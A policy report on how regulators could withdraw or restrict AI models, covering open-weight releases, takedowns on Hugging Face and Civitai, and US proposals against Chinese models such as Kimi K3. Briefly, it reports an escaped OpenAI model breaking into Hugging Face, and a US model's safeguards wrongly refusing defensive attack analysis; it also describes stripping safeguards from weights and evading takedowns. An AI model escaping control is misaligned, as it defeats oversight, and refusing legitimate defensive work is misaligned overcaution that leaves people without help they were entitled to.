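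The July text is unusually specific about open weights. It defines deployment to include letting other people copy or modify a model, so publishing weights clearly counts as deployment. It also lists the release of weights among the changes that call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had safely hosted a model for a year therefore couldn't rely on its old assessment to publish the weights.

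The July text excuses a model for giving information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the other source isn't itself a general-purpose AI model. This limits a developer's defence that a rival's open-weight model already gives the same dangerous information. Without the condition, each published model would lower the standard for the next one.

A larger gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The 10²⁶ threshold counts the computing that went into a model and into any earlier model the developer modified, but it doesn't appear to count the computing that went into another company's model used for distillation. A distilled model could therefore be well below the threshold and still have some of the abilities of a model far above it. The under secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it,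 so Congress would have to pass another law to cover small models if they became dangerous.

The government could not use any of the three blocking powers to recall weights that people had already downloaded. The powers would also have little effect on a developer in China with no American offices, which is one reason for the separate proposals against Chinese models. The June shutdown succeeded within hours because nobody outside Anthropic held the weights.

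Hashim and colleagues consider delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models still trail the best hosted ones by about three months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, several generations of them could appear in that time. All three bills will also lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in April 2027, most of its rules would take effect in October 2028.

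## Taking published weights off Hugging Face, Civitai and other model hosts

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't switch the model off as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so a regulator has to go through the model hosts. A licence for hosts could require them to delete a model when the regulator orders it. Developers and hosts have already withdrawn models for their own reasons, and what happened to the copies is the best available evidence of what such orders could achieve.

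*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face, the largest general host, carried over 300,000 models in August 2023. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts the number at over 1.2 million. Civitai specialises in image generators, and Microsoft's GitHub mainly hosts ordinary software. Of the 11 hosts that Gorwa and Veale listed, nine were at least partly American, so a US licence would cover most of the well-known hosts. One of the other two, Shoggoth, was a peer-to-peer network with no known home country and no content policy.

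Hosts also make models easy to find and use. Civitai shows sample pictures from each model, and Hugging Face lets visitors try many models in a browser or send one to a rented computer with one click. A host can switch these features off without deleting the model.

### How copies spread

Anyone who downloads a model can keep it, upload it to another host or change it. People often change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that takes less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small extra file, called an adapter, that works only in combination with them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a count of over 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models, on Civitai.

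People also share weights by torrent. Each downloader's computer holds pieces of the file and passes them to the others, so there is no central website that a regulator could order to delete it.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. CyberScoop reported that several torrents of the model were soon available, and that one person had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

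On 20 March a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about llama-dl, a repository (a project's folder on GitHub) that helped people download the weights. Meta (2023) also asserted that all or most copies of the repository on GitHub infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories.

One letter covered 403 repositories, but GitHub could find them only because it records which project each copy came from. It has no such record of files that people download and share elsewhere, and the complaint had no effect on the torrents. At the end of March, the owner of llama-dl filed a counter-notice. GitHub restored the material, and Meta seems to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

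The owner argued that copyright didn't protect the material, a argument that would also weaken developers' private licences. A removal order under a provider licence wouldn't depend on copyright, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the torrents. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for much wider download, which left little reason to pursue the copies.

Microsoft acted much faster a year later but still failed to withdraw a model it had published too early. In April 2024 its researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A developer that published weights before getting its licence would probably be unable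 to withdraw them either.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway made the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the model as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request, according to the discussion in Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*.

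A more serious case against the model came in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions used to train Stable Diffusion, contained images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, a researcher at the Observatory, told the Associated Press that legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion for download, especially versions that lack safeguards and are often used to make abusive images (reported in Fortune, 2023).

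The model stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for another eight months. Runway deleted it on 29 August 2024 and called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Around January 2025, Hawkins and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face with over 3 million downloads a month. Thiel had wanted hosts to remove the model, but instead Runway deleted its own page. The model's licence allows people to redistribute it, so Runway could not remove anyone else's copy. An order to a licensed host would have to cover every copy on the site.

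The 3 million downloads can't be read as a count of people, because programs can download the same model again each time they run. Gorwa and Veale note that Hugging Face reported 40 to 60 million downloads a month for its most popular models when the entire site had about 18 million visits. There is also no figure from before the withdrawal to compare with, so the downloads show that the model was still easy to get, but not whether fewer people got it.

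Deleting every copy of the original model would still have left the models built from it. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai and found that most derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its larger successor, SDXL.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai tried to remove a whole category of models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", almost all designed to produce realistic images of a particular person. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters depicting real people, about 15% of all adapters on the site. Most of the subjects were women, and many of the models were evidently meant for making sexual images of people without their consent.

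Hugging Face had far fewer such models. Hawkins and colleagues checked two model families more closely in December 2024, leaving out models with very few downloads. The next table gives their results.

| Models depicting real people | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants | 799 of 7,119 | 11 of 3,872 |
| Flux variants | 1,085 of 3,072 | 186 of 1,286 |

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Earlier counts suggest a similar total of about 46,000 by May, if uploaders kept adding about 2,400 a month as they did at the end of 2024.

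Users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord before the ban, after Civitai hinted earlier in May that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. When Civitai announced the ban, it gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their models, and the archivists used that time to copy more. Gorwa and Veale had seen the same reaction on a smaller scale two years earlier, when Civitai tightened its rules and a user reported spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on their list. Fairness to uploaders would usually require a regulator to give notice of a removal, but that notice also gives everyone else time to make copies.

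404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face by July 2025. That is about one in ten, within two months of their deletion. The share that survived must be higher, because this count leaves out private copies and copies on other websites, and hundreds of people in the Discord group were still finding and uploading models.

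The copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. The archivists had built a separate website where visitors could enter a model's old name or address and get links to the new copies. When reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of some models, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

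Deletion also failed to stop models from circulating in the longer run. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected the links that users of a 4chan board for fake sexual images shared between late January and early March 2026. They found 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexually explicit, and 98.7% were on a single archive site. Roughly 900 of those (63%) had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available to download.

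Cui and colleagues collected only links that still worked, so they could not count models that had disappeared for good, and the 63% is not a survival rate. They found that people who look in the right place can find many deleted models, most of a year after Civitai's ban.

Hosts are more effective at restricting access when they check models before publishing them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model in their study designed to produce photorealistic minors. Some of the blocked uploaders may have gone elsewhere, but their models didn't reach Civitai's audience.

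### Why file matching misses altered models

A host can enforce a ban most easily by comparing each upload with a list of forbidden files. A standard formula, SHA-256, turns any file into a short code that works as a fingerprint, and identical files always have the same code, whatever their names. Civitai labels every model with its code, and the archivists' website let people search by it.

Hugging Face could therefore have found many of the 5,000 models despite their vague names. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their codes. A licence could require hosts to share such lists and check uploads against them, which would probably catch most people who re-upload files without thinking about it.

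But it would catch only exact copies. These codes are designed to reveal tampering, so the smallest change to a file gives it a completely different code. Developers often change weights for ordinary reasons, such as saving them in another format, rounding the numbers so that the model fits on a smaller computer, or training the model further. Each version does much the same job as the original, but its code isn't on any list.

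A host could compare models' weights, since a lightly retrained copy usually stays close to the original. That requires much more computing than checking a code, and it would not detect adapters, which contain none of the original model's weights, or models that a rival made by distillation.

It would also not help when people rebuild a banned model from permitted parts. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J, an open language model, on a published collection of over 130 million 4chan posts to make GPT-4chan, which wrote hateful messages. Hugging Face blocked access to it, but GPT-J and the posts remained available, so somebody else could repeat the training. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, another model based on GPT-J, which criminals use to write malicious software and phishing emails. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, withdrew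 it after an outcry. Others reconstructed it and GitHub removed their versions, but Gorwa and Veale found several imitations on the site four years later.

Hosts could instead test what a model does. In 2026 the research group AI Forensics tried nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nudes without the testers trying to get past safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Testing over a million models would be hard, but a regulator could start with the most downloaded. It would be harder to test whether a model can give skilled help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, because this needs expert judges, and further training can bring out an ability that the tested version seemed to lack.

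### Gated downloads and the hosts' discretion

Hosts often prefer to make a model harder to get rather than delete it. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading a model. Hosts don't verify those details, so Gorwa and Veale say this could amount to "friction theatre". Hugging Face used a stricter system for Llama 2, which let only people with approved email addresses download the weights.

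A licence could make identity checks compulsory, which would give investigators a list of first recipients. But the checks would cover only the first download, and recipients can then share copies. Meta approved each recipient of the original LLaMA individually, yet the model was on 4chan about a week after its release. Similarly, Hugging Face staff could find no form of gating in 2022 that would ensure people used GPT-4chan only for research.

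Giving hosts a duty to remove dangerous models would also give them more reason to remove merely awkward ones. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing the licence of a program used in the model, which forbade political activities. Hugging Face later said the removal request came from the rights holder, and it remains unclear whether officials were behind it. Chinese authorities had sent GitHub similar requests in 2021, and GitHub apparently refused to remove the material worldwide. Hosts' removal practices vary widely, so a licence that didn't define what they must remove would leave much of that decision to each host.

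The exact wording of a host's rules matters too. Hawkins and colleagues thought that Hugging Face already banned all models of real people who had not consented, but 404 Media found no explicit ban in its policy. At the end of 2024, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, provided the models' sample pictures were not suggestive.

### Payment companies as gatekeepers

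In 2023, Civitai had written rules against sexual images of real people, and journalists had repeatedly shown that its models were being used to make them. It banned the models only when its card payment processors applied pressure. The processors did not have to inspect any models, because they could threaten Civitai's income and leave it to work out how to comply.

Computing companies have the same kind of power, but a narrower reach. In 2023 OctoML, whose computers generated images for Civitai's visitors, stopped working with Civitai days after an investigation found that the site could produce images that might count as child pornography, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. This threatened Civitai's online image service but could not affect models that people ran on their own computers.

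Payment pressure worked on Civitai because it sells memberships and credits. It would do little against the people who make the models, because they earn almost nothing from them. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that all the celebrity models together had received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly a cent for every 100 downloads. Torrents have no card payments to cut off, and archives that volunteers run for free have little income to lose. Hugging Face depends less on people who pay for image models. It was worth about $4.5 billion in 2023, and its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Its corporate customers and investors probably have more influence over it than a card processor does.

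Private pressure of this kind also has no appeal procedure. The deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might well use for satire, but the ban made no exception for them. Under a host licence, a regulator would at least make the decision, and a court could overrule it. The licence would also apply to dangers that payment companies may not notice, such as a model with hidden chemistry capabilities, because these don't hurt their reputation as pornography does.

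### What removal still achieves

After Civitai's ban, people who wanted a model of a particular celebrity could no longer search for the name on a popular website and look at sample pictures. They had to know that the archive existed. Removal also stops people from running a model on the host's own computers, which matters for those who lack the hardware or skill to run it themselves. The earlier cases suggest that such obstacles deter many casual users.

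Nobody has measured how many people still use the celebrity models that Civitai banned. Before the ban, people downloaded these models from Civitai about 570,000 times a month on average. Counting downloads from the archive and the copies on Hugging Face would show how much of that traffic continued. But it would still measure availability more than use, because people run the models on their own computers, where, as Hawkins and colleagues note, no host can see how much they use them.

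Cui and colleagues came closer to measuring use by studying the images themselves. In 41 days they found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the 4chan board. They used a commercial detector to estimate which models made them, and it attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from China. These estimates cover one forum and include no comparable count from before Civitai's ban, so they can't show whether the ban reduced the total.

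Civitai's ban on models of particular people missed much of the problem. About 56% of the images and videos depicted people who were not celebrities. Making a convincing fake used to require a model of the specific person, trained on several photographs. Newer tools need only one photograph and a general-purpose model, which the ban didn't cover, so some of the demand has moved to them.

Most people on the board posted a photograph and asked for a fake, which a small group of skilled users made for them. The most productive of these users made 780 items, or about 19 a day. Removing a model from hosts can stop the requesters from running it themselves, but one skilled user with a saved copy can still supply them.

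Removal could work better against the most capable models because their files are so large. Almost anybody can keep an adapter, but a language model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter. Fewer people would have stored such a model before a removal order, and most of its users would depend on an inference provider that the state might also license. Still, the largest version of LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, would take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it spread by torrent without difficulty. A handful of well-equipped groups would be enough to keep a model in circulation.

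## Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on its own platform. K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less to use than comparable American models. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, which total 1.56 terabytes, on Hugging Face. Anyone with enough computing power could then run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, as the technology newsletter Interconnected pointed out.

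The US government could not shut down K3 as it had shut down Fable 5 in June, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and no longer held the only copy.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a 20 July Axios report that officials responded to K3's launch by reviving three proposals. These were a trade blacklisting of several Chinese AI companies, a security advisory against their models, and an executive order that would make American companies liable for breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Objections inside the government had previously stopped all three.

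Price explains much of the demand for Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.87 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half by using models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Kimi, even as its usage rose.

Officials also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the company had trained K3 on Fable 5's answers and used advanced American chips, some of them in Thailand, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to contribute to K3's training, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

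### The tools that officials discussed

American companies need a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A listing restricts exports to a company but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. For example, Coinbase uses GLM-5.2, a model made by Zhipu, which is already on the list.

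Treasury sanctions go further, because Americans generally may not do business with or provide services to a sanctioned company. On 22 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft, according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review notes that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Sanctions could therefore plausibly cover requests that Americans send to Moonshot's own servers.

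The Commerce Department can also block transactions in information technology that involve a "foreign adversary". In June 2024 it used this power to ban the products of the Russian company Kaspersky, arguing that Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has deep access to users' computers. In January 2025 it used the power to ban certain technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. For AI, Commerce could name Moonshot or define a class of Chinese models, and forbid American firms to host the models or pass requests to their operators.

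The president could declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models. Officials also suggested a ban on government use, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements and hostile congressional hearings. Axios's government sources thought a formal ban might be unnecessary, because procurement rules, threats and publicity could persuade American companies to drop the models.

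### What the government had done by December

The government has the firmest legal ground when it restricts its own purchases. On 20 October it published a Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July, that told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order rests on a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, and lets agencies ask for exceptions. The order does not apply to national security systems. Experts expected software firms and cloud providers to become warier too, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026).

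An agency can obey the order only if it knows which model a product contains. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that two House committees have proposed an "AI bill of materials" to tell buyers which models a product contains.

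On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely (House Select Committee on China, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule covers chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It may slow the training of K3's successors, but it does not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

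Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any company over distillation or adopted a general ban. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China were still only recommending limits in a joint report. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, which would leave most private use unrestricted.

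The committees had been pressing companies since April, when they wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, and they added DoorDash in July. Airbnb told them that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and that one of these models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

| Tool | What it restricts | Does it cover a free download? | Latest step |
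|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American exports to the company | No | Zhipu listed; DeepSeek held back in June |
| Treasury sanctions | Business with the company | Doubtful | Threatened in July |
| Commerce's transaction power | Dealings in a foreign adversary's technology | Doubtful | Discussed |
| Emergency declaration | Transactions that the president names | Doubtful | Discussed |
| Procurement ban | Purchases and use by federal agencies | Yes, on agencies' systems | In force against DeepSeek |
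| Informal pressure | Nothing by law | Yes, if a company gives way | Under way since April |

### Whether a free download is a transaction

Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and expert on export and transaction controls, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights. According to Interconnected's summary of his argument, a download may count as an exempt transfer of "information" rather than a controlled service or other transaction.

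Treasury sanctions, Commerce's transaction power and an emergency declaration all rest largely on IEEPA. Congress amended the act in 1988 so that presidents could not use it to regulate imports of informational materials, such as books and films. If published weights are informational materials, this exemption limits all three tools.

Federal judges relied on the exemption in 2020 to block Donald Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. But TikTok carries videos, and the government could argue that model weights are more like a machine, because nobody reads them and they are useful only when a computer runs them.

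Treasury faced a similar problem in 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. GitHub removed the project's code, but Treasury later clarified that Americans could copy it and post it online. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury could not sanction the parts of Tornado Cash that ran automatically and that nobody could change, because they were nobody's property. Moonshot can't change or recall downloaded copies of K3 either, though it still claims rights over them through its licence.

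The First Amendment is a separate obstacle. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, required a licence to export it, and counted publishing the code online as export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 an appeals court panel in California ruled that the program's source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the court never reheard it. Another appeals court ruled later that year that the First Amendment protects source code.

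The newsletter writer polispandit, in *Banning What Beats Us*, calls this fight the closest legal precedent for controlling published weights. That may be right, but the two situations are not very similar. Programmers write and read source code, whereas an automatic process produces weights, which people cannot understand by reading them. Bernstein also wanted to publish his own work, while an American user of K3 would be claiming a right to receive someone else's work from abroad. The Supreme Court recognised a right of that kind in 1965, for foreign political mail.

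Before K3, the government had chosen not to control published weights. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that in 2024 a Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting exports of the open-weight models then available, while keeping the power to do so later. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, since abandoned, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It excluded weights that the developer had published, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a spy would have no reason to steal them. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

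### The contract in K3's licence

Moonshot's licence has made K3 easier to regulate. Any company that sells access to K3 and has total revenue above $20 million over 12 months must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold. Earlier Kimi licences did not require inference providers to sign an agreement. Companies can use K3 internally without paying.

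A signed contract removes most of Harrell's doubt. Commerce could block the agreement as a transaction with a foreign adversary. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American provider that carried out the agreement would be doing business with a sanctioned company. The provider would then have no lawful way to meet Moonshot's terms, and a large provider would almost certainly stop offering K3.

Moonshot had good reasons to accept this risk. It had so little computing power of its own that it had to pause new sign-ups after launching K3, so it needed other companies to serve its customers. Training K3 had also been expensive, and Moonshot wanted a share of those companies' income.

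The contract requirement doesn't cover every user. A provider with less than $20 million in revenue can sell K3 without a contract, so a rule against contracts wouldn't apply to it. A company that runs a Chinese model only for itself, as Airbnb does with Qwen, has no contract either. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer. If weights can't be copyrighted, as Henderson and Lemley suspect, a provider might ignore Moonshot's terms, which would raise Harrell's question again. Moonshot could also drop the clause from its next model's license, but it would lose the revenue.

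### Who can run a model of 1.56 terabytes

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. For K3, the best candidate is hardware, because a model has to fit into the memory of specialised chips to answer at a useful speed. K3's weights alone would need 49 of the best gaming graphics cards of 2025, which had 32 gigabytes each, or at least 12 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. The user's text takes up additional memory.

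Users often shrink a model by rounding its parameters from the usual two bytes each to about half a byte. That won't help much with K3. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 trillion bytes, or about 0.56 bytes each, so Moonshot has evidently done most of the rounding already. Rounding them to half that size would leave 780 gigabytes and would usually make the answers worse.

Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to run it on someone else's machines, so inference providers can control access to it. They have much the same control over their customers as the operator of a hosted model, but few seem eager to use it. Microsoft tells customers in its documentation that the models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess the risks. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested a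 specific Chinese model.

A customer can avoid the inference provider by renting chips from a cloud company and loading the weights. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $8,000 a week. A criminal gang could pay that, though a curious teenager probably wouldn't. The order would look like any small AI company's, and cloud companies don't normally inspect which models their customers run.

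Identity checks at cloud companies would help enforce the November chip rule, which depends on whether the customer is a Chinese AI firm. They would be much less useful against an American with a valid passport who is planning a crime, though they would give the police a name afterwards. Tom's Hardware points out that an American company could host a banned model through a foreign subsidiary, but would then have to get past the cloud company's checks and avoid the reach of American export law.

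An American ban would not reach foreign inference providers or Moonshot itself. Someone who only wants the website or app could use a VPN, although blocked payments and missing apps would still make access harder. In K3's first weeks, losing American providers would have noticeably reduced supply, because Moonshot could not meet demand. That shortage will last only until Moonshot or other foreign companies add capacity.

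People can run smaller models on their own computers without a provider. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on the answers of its R1 model, and the smallest could run on a laptop. Two of the six were versions of Meta's Llama. A rule against Chinese models would have to specify whether an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers counts as Chinese. Companies also train downloaded models further on their own data, which makes it hard to classify the result as foreign or domestic.

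### How long the hardware barrier lasts

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months. The House committees give a more recent figure for hacking. They cite an American developer, which they don't name, that reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous to release to the general public five months earlier. Safeguards like those on Mythos Preview would not have helped with Zhipu's model, because anyone can strip safeguards from published weights for a few thousand dollars in computing.

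The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The finding is alarming because it concerns the same ability that led the government to restrict American models in June, although the five-month gap it reports is close to six months and it comes from a competitor of Zhipu's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, separately called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

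Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming card matched the best models overall from six to twelve months before. If the same lag applied to hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would run on a gaming computer between October 2026 and April 2027. The lag for hacking may be longer, because the estimate comes from general benchmarks, which developers often tune small models to do well on, and long attacks may depend more on a model's size. Even so, control over the companies that run the largest models probably delays the spread of an ability by months rather than years.

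### Arguments for a ban

The House committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect AI models to be harder to remove, since companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described cheap technology exports as a way to create lasting dependence.

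The comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system but could switch away from most others almost immediately.

These models also pose security risks to the companies that use them. The American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects politically sensitive in China. A company that runs the model on its own servers keeps its data at home but still gets the insecure code. Either a ban or a careful review of the code would protect the company from these flaws.

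Restricting American companies' use of Chinese models is a poor way to stop attackers. In late September and early October, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees cite the breaches as an early warning, but restricting which models Airbnb or DoorDash can use would not have prevented them.

A ban could also hurt cybersecurity defenders. After an escaped OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the company asked a leading American model to help analyse the attack. The model's safeguards wrongly blocked the requests as hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

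### Arguments for testing and for open access

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before it enters the American market. This requirement would be close to a provider licence, which Just Security points out China already imposes on foreign chatbots. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw, but only from companies that sell access to it.

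The other essay, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, proposes starting with published tests, turning them into voluntary standards and using the results to justify restrictions. Its author, a former State Department official, thinks a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. Testers don't need the developer's cooperation when the weights are public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested R1 within a week of its release, though the results went unpublished for months. In the summer of 2026, the center and its British counterpart assessed K3 within days. The author estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations.

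The outcome would depend on what the tests measure. The Center found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That difference matters much less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, since an attacker can remove the refusals cheaply. A useful test would measure what a model can do without safeguards, but a strong American open-weight model might fail that test too. The former official expects no Chinese model to come close to passing, so in practice the standards could become the ban that the essay warns against.

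Supporters of open access say that the law should punish misuse rather than restrict the software. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a fellow of the Atlantic Council and a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, proposes enforcing existing laws against fraudulent accounts and trade secret theft, limiting access to advanced chips, and letting the government choose not to buy Chinese models. That approach works against a company such as Moonshot only where American law can reach it, and it may not work at all against an anonymous hacker abroad.

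The same camp argues that a ban would reduce competition. In a letter on 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies urged the government not to restrict the models, citing a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. OpenAI later signed the letter. Anthropic did not, but says it opposes a blanket ban on open weights and wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states.

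The administration has defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). One way to reconcile these positions is to offer businesses a domestic substitute. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September. This could reduce dependence on China, but American weights would also be impossible to recall once released.

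China could do more than the United States to stop the supply of Chinese open-weight models, because it can act before a company publishes the weights. On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models with the country's AI companies, and Stratfor's *China* (2026) notes that these might cover open-weight models. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. If China adopted such a licence, American companies would lose access to new Chinese models without any American ban, but they could keep using K3.

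## What the cases share, where they differ and where an AI licence would leak

The table compares eight cases in which governments or payment companies pressed a business to withhold a service. The businesses range from VPN sellers to the developer of the best AI model. The table leaves out the American proposals against Chinese models, because the only one in force covers federal agencies' own purchases. A blank cell means that nobody seems to have measured that item.

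| Case | Who had to comply | Leverage | Provider compliance | Circumvention or displacement | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
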